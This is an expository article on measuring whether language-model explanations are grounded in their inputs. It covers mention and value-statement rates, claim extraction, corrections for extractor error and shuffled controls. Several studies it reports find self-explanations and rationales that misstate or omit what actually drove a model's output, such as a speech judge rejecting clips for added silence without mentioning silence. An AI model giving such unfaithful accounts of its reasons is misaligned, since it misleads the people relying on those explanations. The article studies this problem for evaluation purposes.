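# Measuring whether a language model's explanations are grounded in its inputs: feature mentions, quoted values and qualitative wording

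## What it means for an explanation to be grounded in its inputs

A verbal explanation of a model's output gives reasons, in ordinary language, for one prediction or decision. For example, a bank's model rates a loan application as high risk, and the applicant receives a short explanation saying that her debts are large for her income and that she has missed two payments. Most explanations refer to features, the items of information that the model receives about a case. Some quote a feature's value ("a debt ratio of 0.38"), and many only describe it ("a moderate debt ratio"). The features and their true values for one case make up the input record, and anyone who has that record can check the explanation against it.

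The accuracy of these texts matters legally. A US creditor who rejects a loan application must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions about them (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, 2026).

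### Who decides and who explains

Sometimes the language model makes a decision and then explains it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call this explanation a self-explanation. They doubt that it amounts to introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as the answer and has no separate access to how it produced the answer.

In the other setting, a different model, often a conventional classifier, makes the prediction, and the language model only puts the reasons for it into words. It receives those reasons as a table of feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The usual method for computing them is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides the difference between a model's average prediction and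 its prediction for one case into a signed amount for each feature. A feature's amount is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

Van den Bulck and colleagues built a typical system of this kind. They trained a classifier on German loan applications from the 1970s. For each refused applicant, they gave a language model the applicant's features, the averages among accepted applicants, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. One resulting letter listed the length of the loan first, at 48 months compared with an average of about 18 among accepted applicants.

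A checker can compare the letter with both the feature values and the SHAP table, which lists the classifier's reasons. A self-explanation comes with no such table, so the checker has only the input record and must run experiments to find the model's reasons.

### Groundedness, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is grounded to the extent that its statements about the input match the input record. If the record gives a debt ratio of 0.38, an explanation that quotes 0.38 is grounded on that point and one that quotes 0.83 is not. Groundedness differs from faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasons match what caused the model's output, and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

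Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. They imagined a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on the wrong grounds and has no reason to suspect it. They concluded that human ratings of explanation quality cannot count as evidence of faithfulness, since the raters do not know how the model reached its output either.

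An explanation can describe a feature correctly but be wrong to give it as a reason for the prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues trained a model to predict which Portuguese secondary-school students would fail their final year. They excluded the students' health ratings from training and stated this in the prompt to the language models that wrote the explanations, but the ratings remained in the student profile those models received. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students whose health was fair or worse, against 2% for those in good health. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as something that affects the outcome. One explanation correctly called a student's health "very bad" and added that this could hurt the student's schoolwork. This remark is grounded in the profile and sounds sensible, but it is false as a reason for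 the prediction.

The same model also made grounding errors. On a dataset of Saudi employees, it replaced some people's true values with the value most common among accepted employees. For example, it wrote that employees with outside job offers "have had limited external offers". This phrase contradicts the record even though it contains no number.

Groundedness and faithfulness can differ widely, as an experiment in *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) shows. The researchers took correct SHAP tables, reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign, but left the feature values unchanged. They then gave the falsified tables to four language models. About 98% of the values quoted in the resulting texts were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those values would have found few errors. But compared with the true SHAP tables, the texts ranked at most 6%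 of the features correctly and gave the right direction of influence for at most 31%. The researchers had expected about 4% for direction. They suspect that the models changed some signs back because the falsified ones made no sense, such as goals lowering a football team's chance of an award.

Measuring groundedness requires only the explanation's text and the input record. Measuring faithfulness usually requires experiments on the model, such as removing a feature and observing the output, and the result can depend on which experiment is used. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three established measures can give opposite explanations of the same output the better score.

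The literature has no settled vocabulary, so readers have to check what a paper measured rather than rely on the name of its score. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean fit to everything supplied to the language model, including feature values, so their term covers groundedness. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), research on text generation traditionally used the word in a similar way, to mean support from the input, while research on reasoning uses it to mean a match with the process behind the prediction. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, distinguish factuality from faithfulness. In their example, a system recommends *The Bourne Identity* and the explanation says that it is a spy film like others the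 user enjoys. The explanation is factual but not faithful, since the system picked the film because people who liked those other films also liked this one.

Neither property guarantees that an explanation helps the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a home of its own, either of which is enough to bar admission. A language model cited only the assets. That reason is true and contributed to the refusal, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

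### A running example

An example is a loan-risk model with four features: annual income, debt ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income), number of missed payments, and account age. One applicant's input record might list an income of $42,000, a debt ratio of 0.38, one missed payment, and an account age of six years. The model rates ten applicants, and each receives one written explanation. The counting is the same whether the loan-risk model is itself a language model or a classifier whose SHAP values a language model puts into words.

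Eight of the ten explanations mention the debt ratio. Five of those eight give a number for it and three call it "moderate".

| Debt ratio in the explanation | Explanations | Counts as a mention | Counts as a stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number, such as 0.38 | 5 | yes | yes |
| The word "moderate" | 3 | yes | no |
| Nothing | 2 | no | no |

The mention rate is the share of explanations that refer to a feature, with or without a value. The value-statement rate is the share of cases in which the explanation gives a number for it. For the debt ratio:

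- mention rate = 8 / 10 = 0.8
- value-statement rate = 5 / 10 = 0.5

Both rates use all ten cases as the denominator. Of the eight explanations that mention the debt ratio, five give a number for it. That rate, 0.625, is narrower because it measures how often an explanation gives a number when it mentions the feature. Some papers use "coverage" for the value-statement rate, while Van den Bulck and colleagues use it for mentions.

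The three "moderate" explanations account for the gap of 0.3 between the two rates. A checker can compare a numeric claim, which states a number, directly with the record. A check that looks only for numbers misses qualitative claims such as "moderate", which describe the value in words. Using such wording when a number was available is called qualitative hedging, whatever the motive.

Neither rate depends on whether the statements are true. If all five quoted debt ratios were wrong, the value-statement rate would still be 0.5. A separate measure, value correctness, measures how closely the quoted numbers match the record. The mention rate would also stay at 0.8 if the loan-risk model had ignored the debt ratio.

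### How the measurements developed

Researchers checked generated text against data tables before language models explained decisions. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) studied data-to-text generation, the task of turning a table into prose, using systems that wrote reports of basketball games from tables of about 628 entries per game. BLEU, the standard score at the time, measures how many word sequences a generated text shares with a human-written one. Wiseman and colleagues found that it mainly rewards fluency.

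They therefore trained a classifier to pull facts back out of the text. From a sentence reporting that Atlanta beat Miami 103–95, it should recover the fact that Miami scored 95 points. The recovered facts feed three scores:

- *Relation generation* is the number of extracted facts and the share of them that appear in the table.
- *Content selection* compares the extracted facts with those in a human-written report of the same game. Precision is the share of the system's facts that the human also chose, and recall is the share of the human's facts that the system included.
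- *Content ordering* compares the sequence of facts in the two reports.

On the development data, between 47% and 71% of the facts extracted from the neural systems' reports matched the table, compared with 99% for a simple template that inserted statistics into fixed sentences. BLEU scores reversed the order, with about 7 for the template and 14 for the best neural system. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the extractor found only about 60% of the facts it could have found and because, according to *Data-to-Text Generation with Content Selection and Planning* (2018), Wiseman and colleagues later corrected a bug in how they had built the dataset.

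Relation generation measures groundedness, and content selection is a precursor to counting feature mentions. The work on basketball reports did not address faithfulness to a decision, because those reports don't explain decisions.

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, extended this checking to self-explanations. They had four language models answer questions about short texts and explain the answers, then checked whether each explanation fits the text (factuality) and whether the answer follows from the explanation (consistency). One question concerned the length of a manga artist's best-known series. The text gave 24 for that series and 64 for a different title. The model's explanation gave the series 64 chapters and its answer was 64, so the explanation was consistent but not factual. A check that only searched the input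 for the number would have passed this explanation, because 64 does occur in the text. In another case, the explanation correctly gave one man's birth year as 1835 and another's as 1808, but the answer named the first man as the older, so the explanation was factual but inconsistent.

Ye and Durrett had models answer 250 artificial puzzles and then explain their answers. Simple rules could check whether each explanation was factual, meaning grounded in the input, and consistent, meaning that the answer followed from it. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, 95% of the explanations were consistent and 52% were factual. A stronger model, text-davinci-002, reached 96% and 83%. When Ye and Durrett rejected InstructGPT's answers with nonfactual explanations and moved to its next candidate, accuracy rose from 52% to 75%. Consistency does not establish faithfulness,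 because an answer can follow from reasons that had no part in producing it. Ye and Durrett liken their consistency measure to plausibility.

Checking has since become much easier to set up because it no longer requires a specially trained classifier. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted a general-purpose language model to list each feature's rank, direction of influence and value as the text presents them, leaving the value blank where the text gives none. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the same scheme in 2026 on explanations by five language models across four datasets. In this setting, misquoted values have become a smaller problem than misstated reasons. Depending on the model, accuracy was 93% to almost 100% for stated values, 71% to 99% for direction of influence and 73% to 92% for order of importance. In most of the direction errors, the explanation presented a feature that had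 counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal.

Developers now also use such scores to improve explanations. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares the extracted ranks, signs and values with the SHAP table and sends mismatches back to the language model for revision. For self-explanations, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for mentioning an inserted piece of input if and only if the insertion changed its decision.

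Opinion on self-explanations has become somewhat more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers asked other models to predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The paper also reports failures. In one dilemma about swerving to avoid pedestrians, a model's choice contradicted its own explanation after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

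## Preparing the input record and extracting claims from the text

To compute a groundedness score, an evaluator compares two tables, the input record and a list of the claims an explanation makes about it. A mistake in either table can change the score even if the explanation stays the same, so the evaluator should set the rules for both before scoring anything.

### Features, units and rounding

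The record begins as a list of features, each with the phrases that writers use for it. For the loan-risk model, an explanation might call the debt ratio a "debt-to-income ratio" or "the share of her income that goes to debt". Such phrases cause false matches because they contain the name of another feature. If the list includes "income" as a phrase for annual income, then "her debts are large for her income" will count as a mention of both features, although it describes only the debt ratio.

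The record also needs every other number the language model received. Van den Bulck and colleagues' prompt contained the applicant's values, the averages among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the decision threshold. If an explanation correctly quotes the accepted applicants' average loan length, a checker who has only the applicant's values will mark the number wrong. Storing the average under its own name avoids this.

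Some feature values are codes or ranges. In the student data, health runs from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), so the record should hold both the code and its label. For one German applicant, the data give the checking account balance only as a range from 0 to 200 marks. If an explanation put that balance at 150 marks, a checker could not tell from the record whether it was correct.

An explanation may correctly write a debt ratio of 0.38 as 38%, or an annual income of $42,000 as $3,500 a month. The evaluator converts such figures to the record's unit before comparing them. The comparison also needs a tolerance, because rounding $42,350 to $42,000 is not an error.

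A single tolerance for all features works badly. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two voice recordings and writes a report on whether the same person is speaking. Its checker accepts a number within 0.5 or 5% of a measured value. This margin is sensible for a pitch of 146.4 Hz. But the reports also cite a breathiness index with values such as 0.51 and 0.55, for which the checker would accept almost anything between 0 and 1. In the loan example, the same rule would accept 0.83 for a debt ratio of 0.38.

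The checker also compares each number with every measurement from both recordings, so a value that belongs to the other speaker or to another feature still passes. It is safer to set a separate tolerance for each feature and to compare each number only with the feature the text names.

### What counts as the truth

The simplest source of truth is a table that the evaluator gave to the language model. The evaluator knows exactly what the model received, so a mismatch is an error in the text. However, comparing the text with the table cannot show whether the table itself is accurate. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues assume that the SHAP table describes the classifier correctly. If it does not, an explanation can match the table perfectly and still misdescribe the classifier.

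A recording must be measured before its values can be put in a table. In *AcoustiClaim*, Lin, Zhai and colleagues (2026) asked five audio language models for ten acoustic quantities, such as pitch and the number of pauses, and compared the answers with readings from standard acoustic software. The record should state the software's settings along with the values, because the settings are part of how each quantity is defined. For example, Lin and colleagues count pauses with a silence threshold of −25 dB, and a different threshold would change the count.

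Instruments have errors of their own. To estimate them, Lin and colleagues compared readings from the two halves of the same clean recording. For shimmer, which is small cycle-to-cycle variation in the loudness of a voice, the two sets of readings agreed at only 0.19. They then worked out the highest correlation that any set of claims could be expected to reach with the instrument:

- reliability of a full-length reading = 2 × 0.19 / (1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.32
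- ceiling on the correlation = √0.32 ≈ 0.57

The ceiling for the harmonics-to-noise ratio, a measure of vocal clarity, is 0.84. An evaluator who ignored such ceilings would attribute noise in the instrument to the language model.

A reference value can also be accurate but missing from the model's input. Most of the voices in the main AcoustiClaim test come from artificial mixtures of two people talking at once, with added echo and noise. Lin and colleagues made the mixtures, so they have each talker's clean recording and can measure the voice there, but the language model receives only the mixture. They therefore assign each quantity a tier, which records where its reference value comes from.

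| Tier | Source of the reference value | Quantities in the mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same audio that the model receives | Reverberation score |
| Measurable | The noise level that the researchers chose when mixing | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| Stem-only | A clean recording that the model never receives | Speaking rate, pause count, pause rate, jitter, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio |
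| Masked | The parts of the mixture where a detector finds no overlapping speech | Average pitch, pitch variation |

The Masked tier is a compromise. When the detector misses an overlap, the second voice leaks into the reference. The mask also discards a lot of speech, and in one example it keeps 76 of 606 usable frames.

A feature's tier depends on the dataset. Lin and colleagues also tested the models on real meetings. They took the reference values from the same microphone channel that the models received, so voice and timing quantities are Exact in that dataset.

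The tier affects how to interpret an error. If a model gives a wrong value for an Exact quantity, it has misread a value in its input. For a Stem-only quantity, the second voice may have hidden the answer, and declining to give a number may have been the better response. The same applies to the loan example if the classifier used the account age but the prompt left it out. A column in the record for whether the language model received each value is enough to distinguish these cases.

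Some claims concern what would happen next, and neither a table nor an instrument can settle them. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, studied language models that explain the choices of software agents, such as one that must cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. Whether "moving right is the best choice" is true depends on many later steps, each partly random. Gross and Spieker describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A program known as a model checker then computes exact answers for every state *s*:

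- *V(s)* is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from *s*.
- *Q(s, a)* is that probability if the agent takes action *a* now and acts optimally afterwards.
- *D(s)* is the lowest achievable probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

An action is best if no other action has a higher *Q*. A state is a dead end if its *V* is zero. A state is a bottleneck if blocking it makes the goal unreachable from the start.

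Gross and Spieker questioned three open-weight models about seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a stock-trading task and a dam. For each question type, they chose up to 20 states that their difficulty score ranked as hardest, such as those where two options are nearly tied. The models answered in a fixed machine-readable format, so the researchers didn't need to extract claims from prose. Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the small Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 of a random guesser. When the researchers picked states at random instead, the small model scored 0.55, about the same as guessing. Average scores across the models and the guesser were lowest for recognising whether a group of states contained a dead end (0.59) and naming the worst action (0.60).

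The stated rules count a probability estimate as correct only if it equals *V(s)*, but the random guesser scores between 0.40 and 0.75 on these questions. It would score far lower under exact matching, so the scoring probably gives partial credit for near misses.

The method gives a more certain ground truth than an instrument does, but only where someone can write a formal model of the whole environment. It tests a language model's accuracy on the facts that an explanation would rely on, not the explanation itself. Gross and Spieker present passing this test as necessary for faithful explanations. They hope that results from small environments indicate how far to trust the same language models where no formal model exists, but caution that the results may not transfer to larger tasks.

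### From sentences to rows

After fixing the input record, the evaluator turns each explanation into rows. Suppose the explanation for the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.38 reads: "The main reason for the high rating is a debt ratio of 38%. One missed payment also raised the risk, while a fairly long account history lowered it slightly."

| Feature | Value | Direction | Rank | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
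| Debt ratio | 0.38 | raises risk | 1 | "a debt ratio of 38%" |
| Missed payments | 1 | raises risk | 2 | "One missed payment" |
| Account age | blank | lowers risk | 3 | "a fairly long account history" |

Annual income gets no row because the text does not mention it. The wording column keeps the phrase "fairly long", so a reviewer can check the row without rereading the whole text.

The direction column needs a fixed outcome because SHAP values for "high risk" and "low risk" have opposite signs, and "helped the applicant" means "lowered the risk". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the writing model to describe every contribution relative to the same outcome. Rank usually follows the order of mention, but in a text from *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, "most critically" introduced the feature mentioned last.

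Blank values, where an explanation mentions a feature without giving its number, also need a rule. Suppose an explanation covers four features and gives numbers for two, one of them wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues exclude blanks, which gives an accuracy of 1/2. *An Agentic Approach* counts blanks as correct, which gives 3/4. Under that second rule, a writer can raise the score by stating fewer numbers.

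Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues drop any extracted feature that is not in the record, so their method does not penalize invented features. It is better to keep the feature's row and mark it as unlisted. Some numbers, however, are not claims, so the checker in *CoLMbo-SV* discards section numbers and labels such as "F1" before it compares anything.

An audit of the extracted rows should score each column separately. *Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports a check of 120 rows that its system extracted from scientific papers. The sample was correct in all 120 rows, the property in 109, the value in 113 and the unit in 113, but only 101 rows were correct in every column. Checking only the values would have given an accuracy of 94%, even though 16% of the rows contained at least one error.

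### Word lists, patterns and a second language model

A word list is the simplest extractor, and it only finds mentions. Patil (2025) used one in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* to check whether explanations of text classifications contained the words that best predict each category. Exact matching requires the same string in the list and the explanation. A looser version lowercases everything, strips punctuation and reduces words to their dictionary form, so that "Payments" matches "payment". The words in a two-word feature must still appear side by side, so "debt ratio" would miss "ratio of debt to income". Neither version recognises a synonym that is not on the list. Baali and colleagues also rely on word matching, and suggest matching by meaning as an improvement.

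Pattern matching can also recover values, using templates such as "debt ratio, then a few words, then a number". The AcoustiClaim parser uses such patterns to find 13 quantities by their names and units. Lin and colleagues audited it on 240 outputs from the four open-weight models, drawn from both sets of recordings. Almost every value it extracted was right (precision 0.997), but it recovered only about three-quarters of what it should have found (recall 0.763).

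Patterns can do better on a narrower task. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), patterns written with the help of a coding agent extracted values such as weight and sodium level from clinical notes with 97.0% precision and 93.7% recall. That system had a predefined list of values to extract from each note, which is not available for explanations, and the researchers had inspected training examples to tune the patterns.

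A second language model handles varied phrasing better. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used GPT-4o as their extractor. To test it, they shuffled the SHAP values among the features before a model wrote 60 explanations, so that every explanation would be wrong. When they compared the extracted claims with the true table, all 60 explanations showed an error in rank or direction. They then ran the extractor on 60 explanations that team members had written by hand. It flagged eight, and seven of these turned out to contain real mistakes or ambiguous wording, which left one false alarm among 53 correct texts.

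These results support using the extractor to screen whole explanations, but they are weaker evidence about its accuracy on single rows. Shuffling usually misplaces several features at once, and one mismatch is enough to flag a text, so the extractor could misread some rows and still catch all 60. The shuffling left the feature values unchanged, so the test does not cover quoted numbers. The researchers also assumed that the 52 unflagged texts were correct. The samples are small, too. With no misses in 60, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, and with one false alarm in 53, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 10%.

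Later work found more false alarms. In *An Agentic Approach*, five language models extracted rows from the same 100 explanations and reported different accuracies, especially for rank. Many errors came from vague wording. In one text about a football match, possession "only slightly" improved a team's chances and attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost, so it is debatable which had the stronger effect. When a revision called possession "the second most impactful factor", the extraction error disappeared. Measured accuracy can therefore rise because the wording is easier to extract, even if the text is no more accurate. To reduce these errors, the researchers had all five models extract the rows and took a majority vote, which improved the results for four of the five.

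Evaluators can also combine the methods, running patterns first and then a language model on whatever the patterns miss. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) did this to find the description of the crime in court verdicts. Patterns alone found the description in 97% of verdicts, a language model in 98.75%, and the combination in 99.5%.

The choice of extractor can change a study's conclusion. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer, and measured how often the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 74.4% with a set of 38 patterns, 82.6% when a panel of three language models also checked the texts that matched no pattern, and 69.7% with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4. One of the twelve models ranked first when the patterns and panel were combined, but seventh under the single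 judge.

Much of this gap arises because the patterns and the judge measure different things. If a text notes that a professor suggested B and then works out B independently, the patterns count a mention. The judge had to decide whether the hint served as a reason, and it answered no. A mention rate should include such cases, so a language model used to measure it should be prompted to count them too. Young had no human labels, and the companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), checked whether its classifiers agreed with each other instead of comparing them with hand labels. Such agreement cannot show which classifier is right.

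### Correcting a rate for extraction errors

An extractor that misses claims makes explanations look vaguer than they are. Suppose a parser with the precision and recall of AcoustiClaim's reports a value-statement rate of 0.60 for the debt ratio. Among 1,000 explanations it has found a number in 600, of which about 598 are real. If those 598 are 76.3% of all the real ones, the total is about 784:

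- corrected rate = observed rate × precision / recall
- corrected rate = 0.60 × 0.997 / 0.763 ≈ 0.78

The apparent share of explanations without a number falls from 40% to 22%. The same bias affects audits of scientific papers. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026) used a language model to count the calculation settings that papers fail to report. The model missed some settings that were reported, which inflated the count, and these misses outweighed its false detections by a factor of eleven.

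The corrected figure of 0.78 assumes that every apparent miss was a claim the parser failed to extract. Lin and colleagues caution that their audit cannot distinguish these misses from abstentions, where the model gave no value. If some were abstentions, the parser's true recall is higher than 0.763 and the correction is too large. If all of them were, the rate stays at about 0.60. It is similarly unclear how many of the outputs from which the parser extracted nothing, 55.6% of the total, were abstentions. Lin and colleagues found that too few outputs had been cut off at the length limit to explain that percentage.

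Precision has a further weakness in this formula: it changes with how often explanations state numbers, so a figure from one dataset may not suit another. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that avoids precision. It uses the sensitivity *q₁*, which is the share of explanations with a number that the extractor recognises, and the specificity *q₀*, which is the share of explanations without a number that it correctly leaves blank:

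- corrected rate = (observed rate + *q₀* − 1) / (*q₀* + *q₁* − 1)

The correction can raise or lower the observed rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. For this judge, an observed rate of 0.60 corresponds to a true rate of 0.50, because false detections outnumber misses.

The parser's error rates may also differ between the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes calibration shared across all models from calibration done separately for each model, and notes that epidemiologists have long warned against using the Rogan–Gladen estimator indiscriminately. Suppose two systems each state the debt ratio in 80% of cases. One writes "a debt ratio of 0.38", which the parser catches 95% of the time, and the other writes "38 cents of every dollar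 she earns", which it catches 60% of the time. Their observed rates are 0.76 and 0.48, and the difference is due entirely to the parser. Lin and colleagues accept that their audit does not rule out parser errors that change the ranking of systems. The audit also left out the one closed model, which produced most of their strongest results.

An audit can avoid most of these problems if it samples the blanks as well as the extracted claims. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of company disclosures, checks the precision of extracted records and runs separate recall checks on empty outputs, because precision doesn't measure what the extractor missed. For the debt ratio, a person might read 100 of the explanations in which the parser found no number, to separate those that gave none from those where the parser missed it. If 45 of them state a number, the corrected rate is 0.60 × 0.997 +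 0.40 × 0.45, or about 0.78.

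## Counting which features an explanation mentions

Once the explanations are rows in a table, an evaluator can count mentions. Let *m(i, j)* be 1 if explanation *i* refers to feature *j*, in numbers or in words, and 0 if it does not. Three rates come from these ones and zeros:

- mention rate of feature *j* = Σ *m(i, j)* / *N*, summed over all *N* explanations
- coverage of explanation *i* = Σ *m(i, j)* / *R*, summed over the *R* features that the prompt asks for
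- omission rate of explanation *i* = 1 − Σ *m(i, j)* / *K*, summed over the *K* features that mattered most in case *i*

In the loan example, the mention rate of the debt ratio is 0.8. Suppose the prompt asks for all four features and one explanation mentions only the debt ratio, the income and the account age. Its coverage is 0.75. If the debt ratio and the missed payments mattered most for that applicant, its omission rate is 0.5, because it leaves out the missed payments.

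### What the three rates measure

The mention rate for a set of explanations has no correct value of its own. A rate of 0.8 for the debt ratio is too low if the debt ratio mattered in every case and too high if it mattered in half of them. The rate is more useful for comparing prompts, models or groups of people. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared groups by telling language models a person's protected attribute, such as sex or age, withholding it, or swapping it for a different value. When the models saw the attribute, some groups that have historically faced discrimination received explanations that covered fewer features or had a more negative tone. An average over all applicants would have hidden these differences, most of which disappeared when the models did not see the attribute.

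Coverage measures whether an explanation addresses what the prompt asked for. Baali and colleagues report coverage of 94.7% for CoLMbo-SV, their system for comparing two voices, and 77.6% for Qwen2-Audio, a general audio model, after training it on the same data. Without that training, Qwen2-Audio covered 25.7% of the features and reached no verdict in 92% of cases. But high coverage does not show that a system has any information about the features it covers. Every system's reports discussed voice-onset time, the delay between the release of a consonant and the start of voicing. The researchers could recover this quantity from CoLMbo-SV's internal speaker representation 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

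Of the three, only the omission rate depends on importance, so a poor list of important features makes it unreliable. That list might contain the features with the largest SHAP values, those an expert would expect to see, or the strongest predictors in past data. Each choice can give a different rate for the same text, so the evaluator should fix the list in advance.

A score can also weight features by importance instead of counting them equally, so that leaving out the main feature lowers the score much more than leaving out a minor one. For example, *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports a "SHAP-mass coverage" of 0.942 for its narratives.

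### How a fixed template can score well

An explainer can score well on all three rates without using the case. If the debt ratio and missed payments are usually the most important features, an explainer that always mentions those two will usually be right.

Suppose two explainers each write about four applicants. Explainer 1 uses a fixed template. Explainer 2 varies which features it mentions and makes some mistakes.

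| Applicant | Most important features | Explainer 1 mentions | Explainer 2 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | debt ratio, missed payments | debt ratio, missed payments | debt ratio, missed payments |
| B | debt ratio, missed payments | debt ratio, missed payments | debt ratio, income |
| C | debt ratio, income | debt ratio, missed payments | debt ratio, income |
| D | debt ratio, account age | debt ratio, missed payments | account age, income |

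Both explainers mention six of the eight important features, so both have an average omission rate of 0.25. The shuffled control distinguishes the two explainers by scoring each explanation against the important features of the other three applicants and averaging the results. The lift is the difference between the real score and the shuffled score.

| | Important features mentioned, own case | Important features mentioned, other cases | Lift |
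|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Explainer 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The template's explanations fit other applicants as well as they fit the applicants they were written for. A fixed template always has a lift of exactly zero when the control averages over all the other cases.

A lift of 0.25 is larger than it looks because the maximum here is well below 1. An explainer that always mentioned the right two features would score 1 on its own cases and 0.58 on the others, because the applicants share important features. Its lift would be 0.42. If all four applicants had the same two important features, even this explainer would have no lift, and the control could not distinguish it from a template. The test set therefore needs cases with different important features.

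The shuffled cases should also have the same outcome as the original. Otherwise, an explainer could gain lift by using one template for high-risk applicants and another for low-risk ones. That lift would show that the explanations depend on the rating, which is usually in the prompt, but not that they depend on anything else about the applicant.

Measuring how much the mentions vary across explanations is a simpler check, because it doesn't require a list of important features. Explainer 1 mentions the same set of features for all four applicants, while Explainer 2 mentions three different sets. For a single feature, the variance of the mentions is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mention rate, so it is zero when every explanation mentions the feature or none does. Low variation is a reason to suspect a template, but high variation alone is little evidence that the explanations are grounded.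 An explainer that chose features at random would also vary a lot, and its lift would be near zero.

Variation across cases differs from variation across repeated runs. The narratives in *NEURON* mentioned essentially the same features in each of 30 runs. This stability is desirable when the input stays the same, but a template that mentioned the same features for every case would also produce it.

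Baali and colleagues applied the same control to the features behind CoLMbo-SV's decisions and found a lift of only 0.027.

### Rationales that barely change with the input

An evaluator can also change the input and see whether the mentions change with it. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* with six audio language models that judge speech quality, five of which write rationales. The researchers altered one property of a clip at a time, measured how the models' choices changed, and used word lists to check whether the rationales mentioned the alteration.

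The loudness test made 80 synthetic utterances 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter and changed nothing else. Each judge compared the altered clip with the original in both orders. All five pairwise judges favoured the clip that was 6 decibels louder, 54% to 62% of the time, with ties counted as half. Other tests added silence at both ends of a clip, repeated the speech, or replaced a simplified sentence with a fuller one of the same meaning.

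| Change to the clip | How often judges chose the changed clip | Rationales that mention the change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.5% (UniSRM) | under 1% (UniSRM) |
| One second of silence at each end | 6.9% (UniSRM) | at most 1.25% (UniSRM) |
| Fuller wording, same meaning | 57–85% (five judges) | 0–3% (three judges) |
| Speech repeated | 36–52% (five judges) | 5.7–27.9% (four judges) |

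UniSRM is a judge trained specifically to assess speech. In the loudness and silence tests, all of its rationales contained general terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". Counting those terms would give a mention rate of 100% but no information about the clips.

The silence result is better evidence than the loudness result of a gap between what affects UniSRM's choices and what its rationales mention. The loudness result of 57.5% means that the extra volume changed only a small share of the choices, so we wouldn't expect most rationales to mention it. But UniSRM rejected almost all the clips that differed from the originals only in having a second of silence at each end, and its rationales hardly ever mentioned silence.

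The repetition test also shows that mentioning a feature is not always associated with a different decision. When UniSRM's rationale mentioned the repetition, the repeated clip lost 81% of the time, compared with 45% when it did not. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, the figures were 12% and 14%.

These counts depend on narrow word lists. In one comparison, the judge model SpeechJudge-GRM scored two clips of the same speaker saying the same sentence, giving the neutral one 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. Its rationale described flat prosody, slow pacing and unnatural pauses, which are real differences between the clips, but did not call the speech sad. A list of emotion words would count this rationale as missing the emotion. Huo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to what the rationales state explicitly.

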